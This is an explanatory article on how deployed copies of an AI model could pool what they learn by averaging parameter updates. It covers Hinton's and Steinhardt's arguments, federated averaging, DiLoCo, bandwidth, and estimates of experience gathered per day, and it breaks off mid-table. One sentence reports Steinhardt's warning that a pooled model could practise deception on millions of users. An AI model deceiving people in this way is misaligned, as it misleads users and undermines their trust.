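# Knowledge sharing across deployed copies of an AI model through averaged parameter updates

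## What does it mean for copies of a model to share what they learn?

Knowledge sharing across deployed copies is a proposed way for an AI model to learn from all of its users at once. A company that offers a chat model runs many copies of it, each in conversation with a different person. The copies all have the same numerical parameters, so a change that improves one copy can be applied unmodified to every other. The company would compute such a change from each conversation, average the changes and apply the average to every copy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, have argued that AI systems could gather experience this way far faster than any person. Steinhardt estimates that in 2030 the rate could be 2,500 years of human experience a day.

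Most chat models in use do not learn this way. Their parameters stay fixed during conversations and change only when the developer trains a new version.

### Weights, gradients and copies

A chat model might serve a million people at once. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes such a model as large sets of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with code that interprets them. The model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and writes a reply by predicting one token at a time. OpenAI illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's predictions are almost random. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until sensible endings such as "right" or "around" become likely.

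The gradient lists, for every weight, whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the model's error in predicting a text, and how strongly. A program can calculate it for any text after measuring how badly the model predicted that text. An update is the change the developer makes to the weights, often a short step in the direction the gradient gives. The gradient from a single text is erratic because it reflects that text's quirks, so developers average gradients over a batch of texts before each update.

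A copy is one running instance of the model. One server can handle many conversations at once with a single set of weights in memory, so "a million copies" means a million simultaneous conversations on a smaller number of machines.

Suppose a tax office has replaced one of its forms and the model still describes the old one. In one of the million conversations, a user pastes in the new instructions and points out the mistake. That copy can use the correction until the conversation ends, because the correction is in the text it is processing. The model's weights haven't changed, so the other 999,999 copies still describe the old form.

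Pooling would spread the correction to every copy by averaging the changes computed from different conversations. Suppose weight number 7 is 0.500, and the tax conversation would raise it by 0.004 while a conversation about bread would lower it by 0.002. The average is a rise of 0.001, so weight 7 becomes 0.501. The billions of other weights are updated the same way. Averaging also dilutes the correction, because in a batch of a million conversations it makes up one millionth of the result unless other users run into the same form.

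### Why the copies have to be identical

An update that raises weight 7 by 0.001 helps only a model whose weight 7 does the same job. Two models that start training from different random weights may end up equally good at English, but weight 7 in one has no particular relation to weight 7 in the other. Adding one model's update to the other's weights would be about as useful as adding noise. Copies of a single release avoid this problem because their weights are all identical.

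Brains are even less able to share weight changes than two unrelated models, because no two people have the same neurons with the same connections, so there is no common list of weights to which a change could apply. Someone who has learned a subject must put it into words, and the listener has to rebuild the knowledge from those words. Hinton's example, in an article from MIT Sloan, is quantum mechanics, which one person can pass on to another only through "a long, painful process". Pietro Perona, a computer-vision researcher at Caltech, made the same comparison at an October 2023 panel recorded by CBMM (2023), an MIT-based centre for research on intelligence. He said that machines can pass what they have learned to other machines as batches of parameters, "which we cannot do".

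In a 2026 podcast transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes. People speak at roughly 160 words a minute. Even at a generous 20 bits a word, a person would have to talk nonstop for about 600 years to convey that much.

The comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because a trillion bits is the size of the message and not a good measure of the knowledge in it. A parameter update computed from a 2,000-word conversation cannot contain more new information than the conversation did, which at 20 bits a word is at most 40,000 bits. A million such conversations contain at most 40 billion bits, or 4% of Hinton's figure. The copies still benefit because they don't have to put a lesson into words or reconstruct it from them, and they receive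 the lessons of a million conversations at once.

### From mortal computers to digital copies

Hinton came to this argument while making the case for analogue computers that would run neural networks on a few watts. He recommended research into them at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2022. VentureBeat's *At NeurIPS 2022, generative AI and LLMs are hot topics* (2022) quotes the prospect of "something like GPT-3 in your toaster for one dollar". Hinton called these computers "mortal". According to a ZDNET report that Benzon (2022) excerpted, the word meant that each machine's software would be closely tied to its own messy analogue hardware.

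Hinton's view of the trade-off changed a few months later, in the spring of 2023. At the CBMM panel, he recalled an "epiphany" that came while he was thinking about analogue computation and how to save energy. It occurred to him that digital models, which can be copied exactly, might already be a better form of intelligence than brains, and might never have evolved because they need so much energy. For fifty years he had assumed that making AI more like the brain would make it work better, but he no longer believed this.

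Hinton gave the public version in a Cambridge lecture, "Two Paths to Intelligence", on 25 May 2023. The abstract, in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), compares analogue and digital hardware. Analogue hardware needs little power and can exploit the peculiarities of its own circuits, but what it has learned is lost when the hardware dies. A younger analogue machine can acquire an older one's knowledge only by learning to mimic its outputs, which Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful. Digital hardware needs a great deal of power and precise manufacture, but many copies of one model can process different data and average their weight changes. Digital machines can also use backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, which Hinton thinks scales much better than any method yet found for analogue hardware. He concludes that digital computation is "probably"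 far better than biology at acquiring knowledge.

Hinton has stated the point more strongly elsewhere. The abstract for his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol says that averaging makes digital copies millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

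The chatbot example is good evidence, but it concerns training before release. During that training, the developer splits a huge collection of text among many processors that hold the same weights and combines their gradients at each step. The text itself supplies the correct answer for each prediction, which is the token that comes next. Hinton's remark to the MIT Sloan audience that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it" fits this stage well, but it does not describe a million copies talking with users, which under present practice learn nothing lasting from one another through their weights.

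### Steinhardt's version of the argument

Steinhardt extended the idea from training to use in the June 2023 essay *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, which forecasts the properties of a hypothetical 2030 model. Steinhardt credits Hinton with first making the argument about shared knowledge. In Steinhardt's example, ChatGPT talks with millions of users, learns something from each exchange and sends gradient updates to a central server, which averages them and applies the result to all copies. A million copies would accumulate a million hours of conversation, or 114 years, in a single hour, so the model could observe more about human nature in that hour than a person does in a lifetime.

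Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is this:

1. All running copies of a release have the same weights.
2. The copies meet different users and tasks, and a program can compute a useful gradient from what each copy meets.
3. A server can average the gradients of a very large number of copies without losing much of what each one contributes.
4. The server can send the resulting update to every copy.
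5. Therefore each copy soon benefits from the experience of all of them, and a model with enough copies can rapidly learn skills that it lacks.

Steinhardt says that the rate of shared learning depends on how many copies run at once, how quickly they can acquire data, and whether the model can use that data efficiently in parallel. The essay's estimate focuses on the first two factors. Steinhardt considers the third largely settled because developers already train with batch sizes in the millions.

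Companies ordinarily run chat models with identical weights and distribute them centrally, so there is little to dispute in those premises. The claim that conversations provide useful gradients is much less certain, because conversations don't come with correct answers attached. The user with the tax form supplied a correction, but another user might have closed the window, and a third might have thanked the model for the wrong answer. Training a model to predict such transcripts would also teach it to reproduce its own mistakes. The premise about averaging needs empirical testing too, and the result may differ between a skill exercised in a million conversations and a fact that appears in three.

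The essay forecasts what would be feasible and does not claim that companies were already doing it. It also uses the same arithmetic to warn that a model that pooled its conversations could practise deception on millions of people, while con artists become good at it by practising on hundreds.

### Written notes and retraining

Pooling through weights competes with two simpler ways of passing on experience, both in commercial use. These methods exist because deployed models change so little. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, describe language models as "largely static after their initial deployment". Whatever a model picks up within a conversation is gone when the session ends, which they compare to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. Developers have reasons for leaving the weights alone. Tablan, Taylor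 and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, note that each weight update requires computing infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety checks, and risks damaging old abilities.

Learning can also accumulate outside the model. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates what a system stores in its weights from what it stores in the software around them, such as memories and libraries of skills. In the tax example, the copy that received the correction would save a short note about the new form in a shared store, where any other copy could look it up the next time someone asked.

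Putting information in a model's prompt can be very effective. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) questioned a small open model about facts they had invented, such as a metal that melts when it cools. Under lenient grading, the model answered 4% of the questions correctly without the relevant fact and 91% with the fact in its prompt.

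Tablan and colleagues tested shared notes on harder tasks. Their agents handled 97 simulated customer requests at a bank, four times each, with about 700 policy documents to search. After each attempt, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and wrote down a rule for next time. With only this feedback, Mistral Large raised its success rate to 1.6 times that of the same model without notes. When the agent was also shown the correct sequence of actions after a failed attempt, the rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline. Because the requests were repeated, these gains mostly measure how well an agent reuses a lesson on a problem it has already seen.

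The notes also worked across models, which gradients cannot do. Mistral Large gained 22 percentage points from reading notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had written, and Sonnet gained almost 7 from Mistral's. People can read the notes too. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the notes are files that several agents can share, and developers can trace each one to the session it came from, restore an earlier version or delete part of it. Undoing one user's influence on a billion averaged weights would be far harder. A newer feature, which Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) calls "dreaming", reviews past sessions on a schedule and rewrites the notes to combine lessons from many agents.

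Notes also have limits. The copy must find the right note when it needs it, and the note takes up room in the text that the model can consider at once. A rule about a tax form fits in a few sentences, but a sense of when a customer is confused, or of which line of a proof is likely to fail, may be impossible to put into words. Changing the weights has its clearest advantage over notes for this kind of knowledge.

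Periodic retraining does change the weights. The company collects transcripts, selects and cleans them, and trains a later version on them. ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a user who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. It excludes business customers' data by default. Hou and colleagues point out that each round of revision risks eroding what earlier rounds established.

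Retraining is similar to pooling in that both compute gradients from many users' conversations, average them in batches and end with one set of weights in every copy. With retraining, users don't get the correction about the tax form until the next version, which gives the company time to discard bad data and test the result before anyone uses it. With pooling as Steinhardt described it, the correction could reach everyone at the next update, perhaps within the hour, and the company would have to do any checking before then.

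## How are the updates of many copies combined into one?

To update a model from a million conversations, a company has to decide where to compute the gradients and what to send over the network. Each copy could compute a gradient and send it to a server, train on its own data for a while and send its changed weights, or send only the text of its conversations and leave the training to a central cluster. All three methods can end with identical weights in every copy, but they differ enormously in how much data they move and somewhat in how good the resulting model is.

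### Averaging gradients

In the simplest procedure, all K copies start from the same weights, w. Each copy computes a gradient on its own conversation and sends it to the server, which averages the gradients, takes one step and sends the new weights back. If copy k has nₖ tokens of text and gₖ is its average gradient per token, the server computes

w_new = w − η × (n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ + … + n_K g_K) / n

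where n is the total number of tokens and η, the step size or learning rate, sets how far the weights move.

The result is exactly what one machine would get by putting all the conversations into a single batch. Multiplying gₖ by nₖ turns copy k's average back into a sum over its tokens, so the bracket contains the sum of the gradients over all tokens in all conversations. Suppose one copy has two tokens whose gradients for some weight are 4 and 2, and another copy has one token with a gradient of 9. The copies send their averages, 3 and 9. The server computes (2 × 3 + 1 × 9) / 3 = 5, which is also the average of 4, 2 and 9.

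Hinton called this averaging "very democratic" in the podcast that CEOInterviews transcribed, but the equality holds only if the server weights each copy's gradient by the length of its text. An unweighted average of 3 and 9 is 6, which would give a user who typed one line as much influence as one who pasted in a long report. All the copies must also compute their gradients at the same w.

Developers already train large models by averaging gradients across many copies, a method called data-parallel training. The averaged gradient loses nothing compared with one computed from a single large batch. How much more the model learns from a batch of a million conversations than from a batch of ten thousand depends on the critical batch size, beyond which adding data to an update brings sharply diminishing returns.

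The drawback is the amount of data that must be sent. A gradient has one number for every weight, so at 2 bytes per number, the gradient for a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes (TB). Sending that over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes about 27 minutes, and training needs a new gradient at every step.

### Averaging weights after several steps

Copies can send fewer messages if they do more work between them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging for phones, which hold private text and photos and which they expected to upload at 1 megabyte a second or less. In each round, the server sends the current weights to a random selection of phones. Each phone takes several steps on its own data and returns its new weights, wₖ. The server then averages them:

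w_new = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / n

If every phone takes one step on all of its data, averaging the phones' updates is the same as averaging their gradients. With more local steps, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication to train their models.

More local steps can also change the result. In a model with a single weight w, for example, suppose copy A's data fit best at w = 2 and copy B's at w = 4. A's error is ½(w − 2)², with gradient w − 2, and B's error is (3/2)(w − 4)², with gradient 3(w − 4). The curvature is 1 for A's error and 3 for B's, so moving w a given distance from its best value raises the error three times as much on B's data.

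The best shared weight is where the two gradients cancel. Solving (w − 2) + 3(w − 4) = 0 gives 3.5, which is nearer to B's optimum because B's error grows faster. If A trains to 2 and B trains to 4, the average is 3, where the total error is 2.0 rather than the 1.5 at the joint optimum. The average counts 2 and 4 equally because the finished weights show only where each copy's error is lowest, not how steeply it rises. Gradients also reflect the steepness; at a weight of 0, for example, A's gradient is −2 and B's is −12.

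Averaging more often reduces the mistake. If the copies take steps of size 0.1 and go through many rounds, the shared weight settles at these values:

| Local steps between averages | Final shared weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 3.46 |
| 5 | 3.34 |
| 10 | 3.20 |
| 100 | 3.00 |

Smaller steps help too. With ten local steps of size 0.01 the weight settles at 3.47, but each round then makes much less progress.

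Researchers call this effect client drift, where a client is any device or copy that trains locally. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, proved that drift can make federated averaging slower than ordinary training even when every client takes part in every round and uses all its data at each step. For the worst problems they constructed, the error left after R rounds is at least proportional to G²/R², where G measures how much the clients' gradients disagree. In the one-weight example, the average gradient at 3.5 is zero, but the individual gradients there are 1.5 and −1.5, so each copy immediately moves away from the joint optimum.

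SCAFFOLD, the correction they proposed, cancels that pull. Each client i stores an estimate cᵢ of its own gradient, and the server stores the average of these estimates, c. A local step from weight y is then

y_new = y − η × (gᵢ(y) − cᵢ + c)

At the joint optimum of 3.5, A's stored estimate is 1.5, B's is −1.5 and their average is 0. A's corrected gradient is 1.5 − 1.5 + 0 = 0, and B's is also 0, so both copies stay there. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) describes the general case, in which all clients converge to the same optimum if the corrections are ideal.

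The correction doubles the size of each client's message, because the client has to send the change in its estimate along with the change in its weights. The client must also keep the estimate from one round to the next. A hospital or data centre that takes part in every round can do that, but a copy that runs for a single ten-minute conversation has no estimate from an earlier round.

Weight averaging also depends on a common starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 images. The average of two networks had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone if both had started from the same random weights, but it performed badly if they had started from different ones. Deployed copies of one release start from the same weights, and they will do so again in each round of training if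 every copy first loads the averaged weights. Copies that have trained separately for a long time on different jobs are harder to combine, and researchers have developed special methods for merging them.

### DiLoCo and its successors

The one-weight example suggests that copies should average after every few steps. Large language models turn out to be far more tolerant. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted federated averaging to clusters of computers with slow connections between them. One round works as follows:

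1. Each of M workers starts from the shared weights θ.
2. Each worker takes H steps on its own data, typically 500, using the standard optimizer AdamW.
3. Each worker subtracts its final weights from its starting weights, and the server averages the differences into one list of changes, Δ.
4. The server treats Δ as if it were a gradient and passes it to a second, "outer" optimizer, which adjusts θ.

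The outer optimizer, Nesterov momentum, keeps a running total m of earlier changes. With the settings that Douillard and colleagues recommend, it computes

m_new = 0.9 × m + Δ

θ_new = θ − 0.7 × (0.9 × m_new + Δ)

If Δ were the same in every round, the step would grow to seven times Δ. Changes that reverse from round to round largely cancel. The method becomes federated averaging if m is set to zero and both coefficients in the second line are replaced so that θ_new = θ − Δ. Federated averaging did clearly worse in their tests.

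Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model with 150 million weights, using eight workers. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while data-parallel training with the same amount of data and computation reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. Raising H, the number of steps each worker takes between averagings, from 50 to 1,000 made perplexity only 2.9% worse. Each worker's text covered different topics, yet the final result was about as good as with randomly divided text. Drift was therefore much milder than the theoretical worst case. Douillard and colleagues suggest that averaging causes less interference in larger models.

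Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured the cost across model sizes. They tuned each method separately up to 2.4 billion weights, used the resulting trends to choose settings for larger models, and averaged every 30 steps. The table gives the change in loss (prediction error) compared with data-parallel training:

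| Weights in the model | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Adding workers raises the loss less as models grow. Part of DiLoCo's good results comes from its outer optimizer, as the column for one worker shows. A single worker has no other updates to average with, so its lower loss comes entirely from the outer optimizer. At 2.4 billion weights, eight workers have about 1.5% higher loss than one. Charles and colleagues also simulated the network bandwidth a 405-billion-weight model would need for computation to take up half of its training time. Data-parallel training needed 126.5 gigabits a second, and DiLoCo with 300 local steps needed 0.7.

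Later versions cut the traffic further. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) sent the weights in fragments at staggered times, let the workers keep training while messages were being sent, and reduced each number in a message from 32 bits to 4. They trained a one-billion-weight model on 25 billion tokens with two workers. The workers exchanged 1.10 TB in total, compared with 441 TB for data-parallel training, and the loss was about the same (2.66, compared with 2.67 for data-parallel training). They estimated that over a 1-gigabit connection, training would take 0.88 hours with their method and 109 hours with data-parallel training.

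These versions still made fast workers wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) removed the wait by using a central program that merges whatever updates have arrived and gives stalled workers no weight in the average. In a simulation of 1.2 million failure-prone chips, eight such workers spent 88% of the available time on useful training, against 58% for a data-parallel system that could drop failed machines. The five-billion-weight models from the two systems scored about the same. On a mix of fast and slow chips, however, the model averaged only 25.7 on image tasks when the program merged as soon as any one worker was ready, against 37.6 when it waited for all eight. Adding a short grace period for other workers to catch up brought the score back to 37.0 with no idle time.

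The team also averages the lengths and directions of the changes separately, which helped as the number of workers grew. In an ordinary average, changes that point in unrelated directions partly cancel. The average of two perpendicular changes of equal length is only 71% as long as each change, and the average of a hundred such changes is a tenth as long. A million conversations on unrelated subjects would presumably make this shrinkage worse.

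Copies can average their updates without a central server. In the method of *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), each copy averages with one or two randomly chosen others. Averaging with two worked best overall among the serverless methods compared. Researchers still disagree about how much averaging reduces quality, with or without a server. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that DiLoCo can match or beat data-parallel training, but treats poorer averaging as a tradeoff for its savings.

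A DiLoCo worker also trains on far more data than a copy that serves one user. Each worker in the 2023 experiments trained on batches of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 520,000 tokens per step, for 500 steps between averages. A conversation of 5,000 tokens is about one hundredth of one such batch, and a copy that took 500 steps on that conversation would mostly memorise it. The experiments are good evidence that a company could pool learning between a few data centres, each of which had already averaged the gradients from its own users. They provide little evidence about averaging a million sets of weights, each trained on one conversation.

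### Sending the text to a central trainer

The cheapest message is the conversation itself. At about four characters a token, 5,000 tokens of text take up 20 kilobytes (KB), so the gradient for a trillion-weight model is 100 million times as large. The difference adds up quickly across a million conversations:

| What each conversation sends | Size of one message | Total for a million conversations |
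|---|---|---|
| Gradient or changed weights, 2 bytes per weight | 2 TB | 2 million TB |
| Changed weights at 4 bits per weight | 0.5 TB | 500,000 TB |
| Text of the conversation | 20 KB | 20 gigabytes (GB) |

The totals for gradients and weights are higher than they would be in practice, since a server that handles many conversations could add up their gradients and send only the sum. Even so, ten thousand servers would send 20,000 TB per update, while the text of all million conversations would fit on a cheap memory stick.

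In this third procedure, the copies only answer users and send the text of their conversations to a central cluster, along with any feedback, such as a rating or the result of a software test. The cluster computes the gradients, updates its own set of weights and distributes the new version. If it puts all the conversations in one batch and starts from the same weights as the copies, it gets exactly the same update as it would by averaging the copies' gradients.

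Central training also saves memory on the machines that serve users. Running a trillion-weight model takes 2 TB for the weights, at 2 bytes each. Training it with AdamW requires a 4-byte version of each weight and two more 4-byte numbers that track the weight's recent gradients. By the formula in Douillard and colleagues' *Streaming DiLoCo*, that comes to 12 TB, not counting the gradient. If the copies trained themselves, a company would have to buy this memory for every serving machine.

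Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, has described a design of this kind. Millions of copies do their ordinary work. Once in tens of thousands of forward passes (each generating about one token), a copy encounters something new or difficult and sends a few kilobytes of text to a central cluster of a few thousand processors. The cluster trains continuously on these examples. The copies download the latest changes from one another, so all but a few are at most some hours out of date. Gwern compares this to large reinforcement-learning systems, in which many copies of a game-playing program generate experience for one shared set of weights. Those systems tolerate some delay.

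Selecting difficult examples also reduces dilution. If the cluster keeps only the thousand most surprising of a million conversations, the correction to the tax form makes up a thousandth of the update instead of a millionth. The company can also remove duplicates, discard abuse and train on a good example several times. All of this is much harder on a server that receives only gradients, although with gradients users' text can stay on their devices.

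Reinforcement learning for language models, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, already has this structure. One group of machines generates answers and another trains on them. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that software specialised for generating answers can be up to 12 times faster at it than general training software, so developers have a strong reason to keep the two jobs apart. Several groups of trainers can share the work using DiLoCo, but Miahi and Belilovsky could take only four or eight local steps between averages. With more steps, the answers came from weights too far behind those in training, and learning risked becoming unstable.

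### How much information does an update carry?

Hinton compares the trillion bits that copies exchange with the roughly 100 bits in a sentence, according to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of one of his talks. The ratio is ten billion, which fits the claim in Stellar Moments' notes on his lecture at Queen's University that digital copies share information "billions of times more efficiently" than people.

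An update can give the other copies no more information than the conversation and its feedback contain. McMahan and colleagues make the same point about updates from phones, citing the data processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation on data can add information about the data's source. A 2 TB gradient from a 5,000-token conversation therefore carries at most about 20 KB of new information. The success of 4-bit messages in *Streaming DiLoCo* also suggests that much of a message's length is unnecessary.

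This ceiling applies to a single conversation, and Hinton's argument is stronger when the update comes from very many conversations. The text of 100 million conversations takes up 2 TB, as much as the gradient. A person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need about 2,850 years to read it. An update computed from all of it reaches a copy in under half an hour on a 10-gigabit line, and the copy doesn't have to read any of the text. Much is lost because the server adds the gradients together, which doesn't preserve the individual ones. But no human institution has a comparable way to give each member even a rough digest of what all the others have experienced.

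An analogy from Hinton's lecture at Queen's gives a better measure of the advantage than the count of bits. He asked the students to imagine a group of a thousand people who each take one of the university's thousand courses and keep sharing their weights. After a few years, every member knows the content of all thousand courses. Sharing does not make any course shorter or richer, and someone still has to attend each one, so each member gains at most a factor of a thousand, the size of the group. The number of different useful experiences also limits what AI copies gain from sharing, and longer gradients do not make a trillion-weight model learn more from a thousand conversations.

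Sharing updates can also help copies in ways that the upper limit on information doesn't measure. For example, one copy might spend hours searching for a proof that uses only axioms every copy already knows. The proof adds no information in the theorem's sense, but it saves the other copies from repeating the search.

### Getting the new weights to every copy

However the company computes an update, it has to deliver the result to every machine that holds the weights. Sending text makes the upload smaller but not the download. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a reinforcement-learning run by the company Prime Intellect in which machines in different parts of the world needed an average of 14 minutes to receive the 62 GB of weights of a 32-billion-weight model. At that rate, a trillion-weight model would take more than seven hours. Delivery is much faster within a data centre. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026)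 reports that Moonshot AI's software can update the trillion-weight model Kimi K2 across thousands of processors in about 20 seconds.

Over slower connections, developers can exploit the fact that most weights do not visibly change from one update to the next. Models usually run on 2-byte BF16 numbers, which have only two or three significant digits. The earlier example of pooling raised weight number 7 from 0.500 to 0.501. The next BF16 number above 0.500 is about 0.504, so 0.501 rounds back to 0.500 and the copies' behaviour would not change. The trainer keeps a more precise version of each weight, in which small changes accumulate until they are large enough to alter the rounded value.

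In reinforcement learning, the individual changes are much smaller than that, around 0.000003. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same after each update, and over 98% across eight updates, even though about 99% of the gradients were not zero. They therefore sent the copies only the positions that had changed and the new value at each. For a seven-billion-weight model, this reduced the download from 14 GB to about 108 MB, a factor of 130, and gave the copies exactly the same weights as the full download would have.

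At the same ratio, an update to a trillion-weight model would be about 15 GB and take 12 seconds to send on a 10-gigabit line. Gwern's design assumes downloads measured in megabytes, which is right for small models but too low for the largest. The ratio is uncertain at that scale because Miahi and Belilovsky only tested models of up to seven billion weights. It also depends on a small step size. If a company raised the step size so that its model learned more from each update, more weights would change. There was little room to raise it in Miahi and Belilovsky's reinforcement-learning tests, where training became unstable at step sizes above about 0.000005.

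Several systems keep a complete second copy of the old weights just to find which ones have changed, according to *AReaL-DTE* (2026), which presents a method that reconstructs the old values instead. *SparseRL-Sync* reports that the trainer for Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor, saves successive weight changes in ordinary cloud storage, and clusters in different places rebuild the current weights from that series of changes.

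## How much experience could a pooled model gather in a day?

Steinhardt gets 2,500 years a day by multiplying a number of copies by the rate at which a person thinks, which Steinhardt puts at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. A human-equivalent year is the text a person would think in a year at that pace. A copy running at human speed produces 720,000 tokens in 24 hours, so a million copies produce 720 billion. That is a million person-days, or about 2,740 years, which Steinhardt rounds down to 2,500.

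Steinhardt estimated a million copies in two ways, from the hardware a developer would own in 2030 and from the number of people who would use its model.

### The estimate from hardware

A company that has just trained a large model still has the processors it trained it on, and it can use them to run copies. Steinhardt worked out how many in these steps:

1. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Generating one token with it takes 3.5 × 10¹¹, so the same amount of computation could generate about 900 billion tokens. That is 3,400 years of thinking.
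2. A leading model in 2030 would take about 10²⁸ operations to train, some 33,000 times as many as GPT-3. Steinhardt got this number by averaging a projection of past trends with a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus.
3. Bigger models also cost more to run. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data, the cost of each token grows with the square root of the training computation. The years of thinking therefore grow by √33,000, or about 180, which gives 620,000 years.
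4. By the same law, GPT-3 was four times too large for its training budget. Correcting for this gives 2.5 million years.
5. Developers may run short of text to train on. Steinhardt lowered the factor of 180 to about 100 for this reason and settled on 1.8 million years.
6. If the training run lasts 1.2 years at most, the hardware can do 1.8 million years of thinking in 1.2 years. It can therefore run at least 1.5 million copies at human speed.

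The fifth step contains a small arithmetic error. Multiplying 3,400 by 4 and by 100 gives 1.36 million years, not 1.8 million. With the corrected figure, the hardware would run 1.1 million copies, which still rounds to one million.

The uncertainty in the inputs matters far more. Steinhardt's range for the 1.8 million years is 400,000 to 10 million, which would mean 330,000 to 8.3 million copies, or 900 to 23,000 years a day. This range covers only the middle half of the outcomes Steinhardt considered likely, and Steinhardt thought even that was probably too narrow. The speed of each copy is uncertain too (Steinhardt guessed five times human speed, with a range of 0.5 to 20), but it doesn't affect the total. The same hardware could run 300,000 copies at five times human speed or 1.5 million at human speed, and either group would write the same amount.

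The estimate leaves out the computation needed for learning. A central trainer has to process each token again and compute its gradient, which together take about three times as much computation as generating the token. If the same hardware did both the generating and the training for every token, it could run only a quarter as many copies, about 375,000, and the experience gathered would fall to roughly 1,000 years a day. The company could make up the difference by buying more processors. Steinhardt thought an organisation with a strong reason to do so might run ten times as many copies.

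OpenAI may have passed Steinhardt's number of copies years earlier than he forecast. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that the company already had the hardware for tens of millions of "digital workers", though only for the narrow set of tasks that AI can already do. They made the estimate for the research group Epoch AI and called it a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation. It measures human-equivalent work, so a digital worker is not quite the same unit as one of Steinhardt's copies.

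### The estimate from users

ChatGPT had about 13 million users a day in January 2023. Steinhardt assumed that a typical user asked for a few minutes' worth of text, and put the total at 50,000 person-days of text each day, which works out to 5.5 minutes, or about 2,800 tokens, per user. He found it plausible that a later product would be twenty times as large, with 250 million users a day and a million person-days of text. An audience of that size was possible, since Facebook had two billion daily users.

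Steinhardt gave no range for this estimate, and the few minutes per user are a guess. At only two minutes of text for each of the 250 million users, the total would be about 350,000 person-days.

The hardware limits how many copies a company could run, while the number of users indicates how many of those copies would have someone to talk to. A company with spare hardware could set idle copies to work on its own problems, but they would learn nothing about people that way.

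### The count in 2026

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If slightly more than a fifth of them use its models on a given day, OpenAI already has the 250 million daily users that Steinhardt had in mind in his forecast for 2030. Its models would generate 720 billion tokens a day if they wrote an average of 600 tokens, or 450 words, a day for each weekly user.

Counting messages gives a similar result. Feedough's *OpenAI statistics*, a secondary compilation and so a weak source, lists 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day. The replies would add up to a million person-days if they averaged 288 tokens, or a little over 200 words. Many replies are longer, and current models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

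Token counts are more direct, but most of them mix the tokens a model writes with those it reads. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a figure for output alone in February 2024, when he posted that the company generated about 100 billion words a day (quoted in Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think*). That is 133 billion tokens, or 185,000 person-days, almost four times Steinhardt's figure for January 2023 but still less than a fifth of the forecast.

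Later figures are much larger and less clear. On 19 December 2025 (the date given in *Output per frontier AI model*), Altman guessed that an AI company might be generating on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day. According to the transcript in MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation*, he then added that a fair comparison with people would have to count only the model's output, not everything it consumed. His guess may therefore include text that the models only read.

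Companies also publish figures for traffic through their APIs, which other firms' software uses to access a model. In early 2026, OpenAI reported that its API processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute. Google's API processed nearly 32 billion a minute in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Across all its products, Google processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*.

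The last column of the table shows what share of these tokens the models would have to write, and not merely read, to reach 720 billion a day:

| Count | Tokens a day | Person-days, if the models wrote every token | Share they must write to match the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2024 (written only) | 133 billion | 0.19 million | below the forecast |
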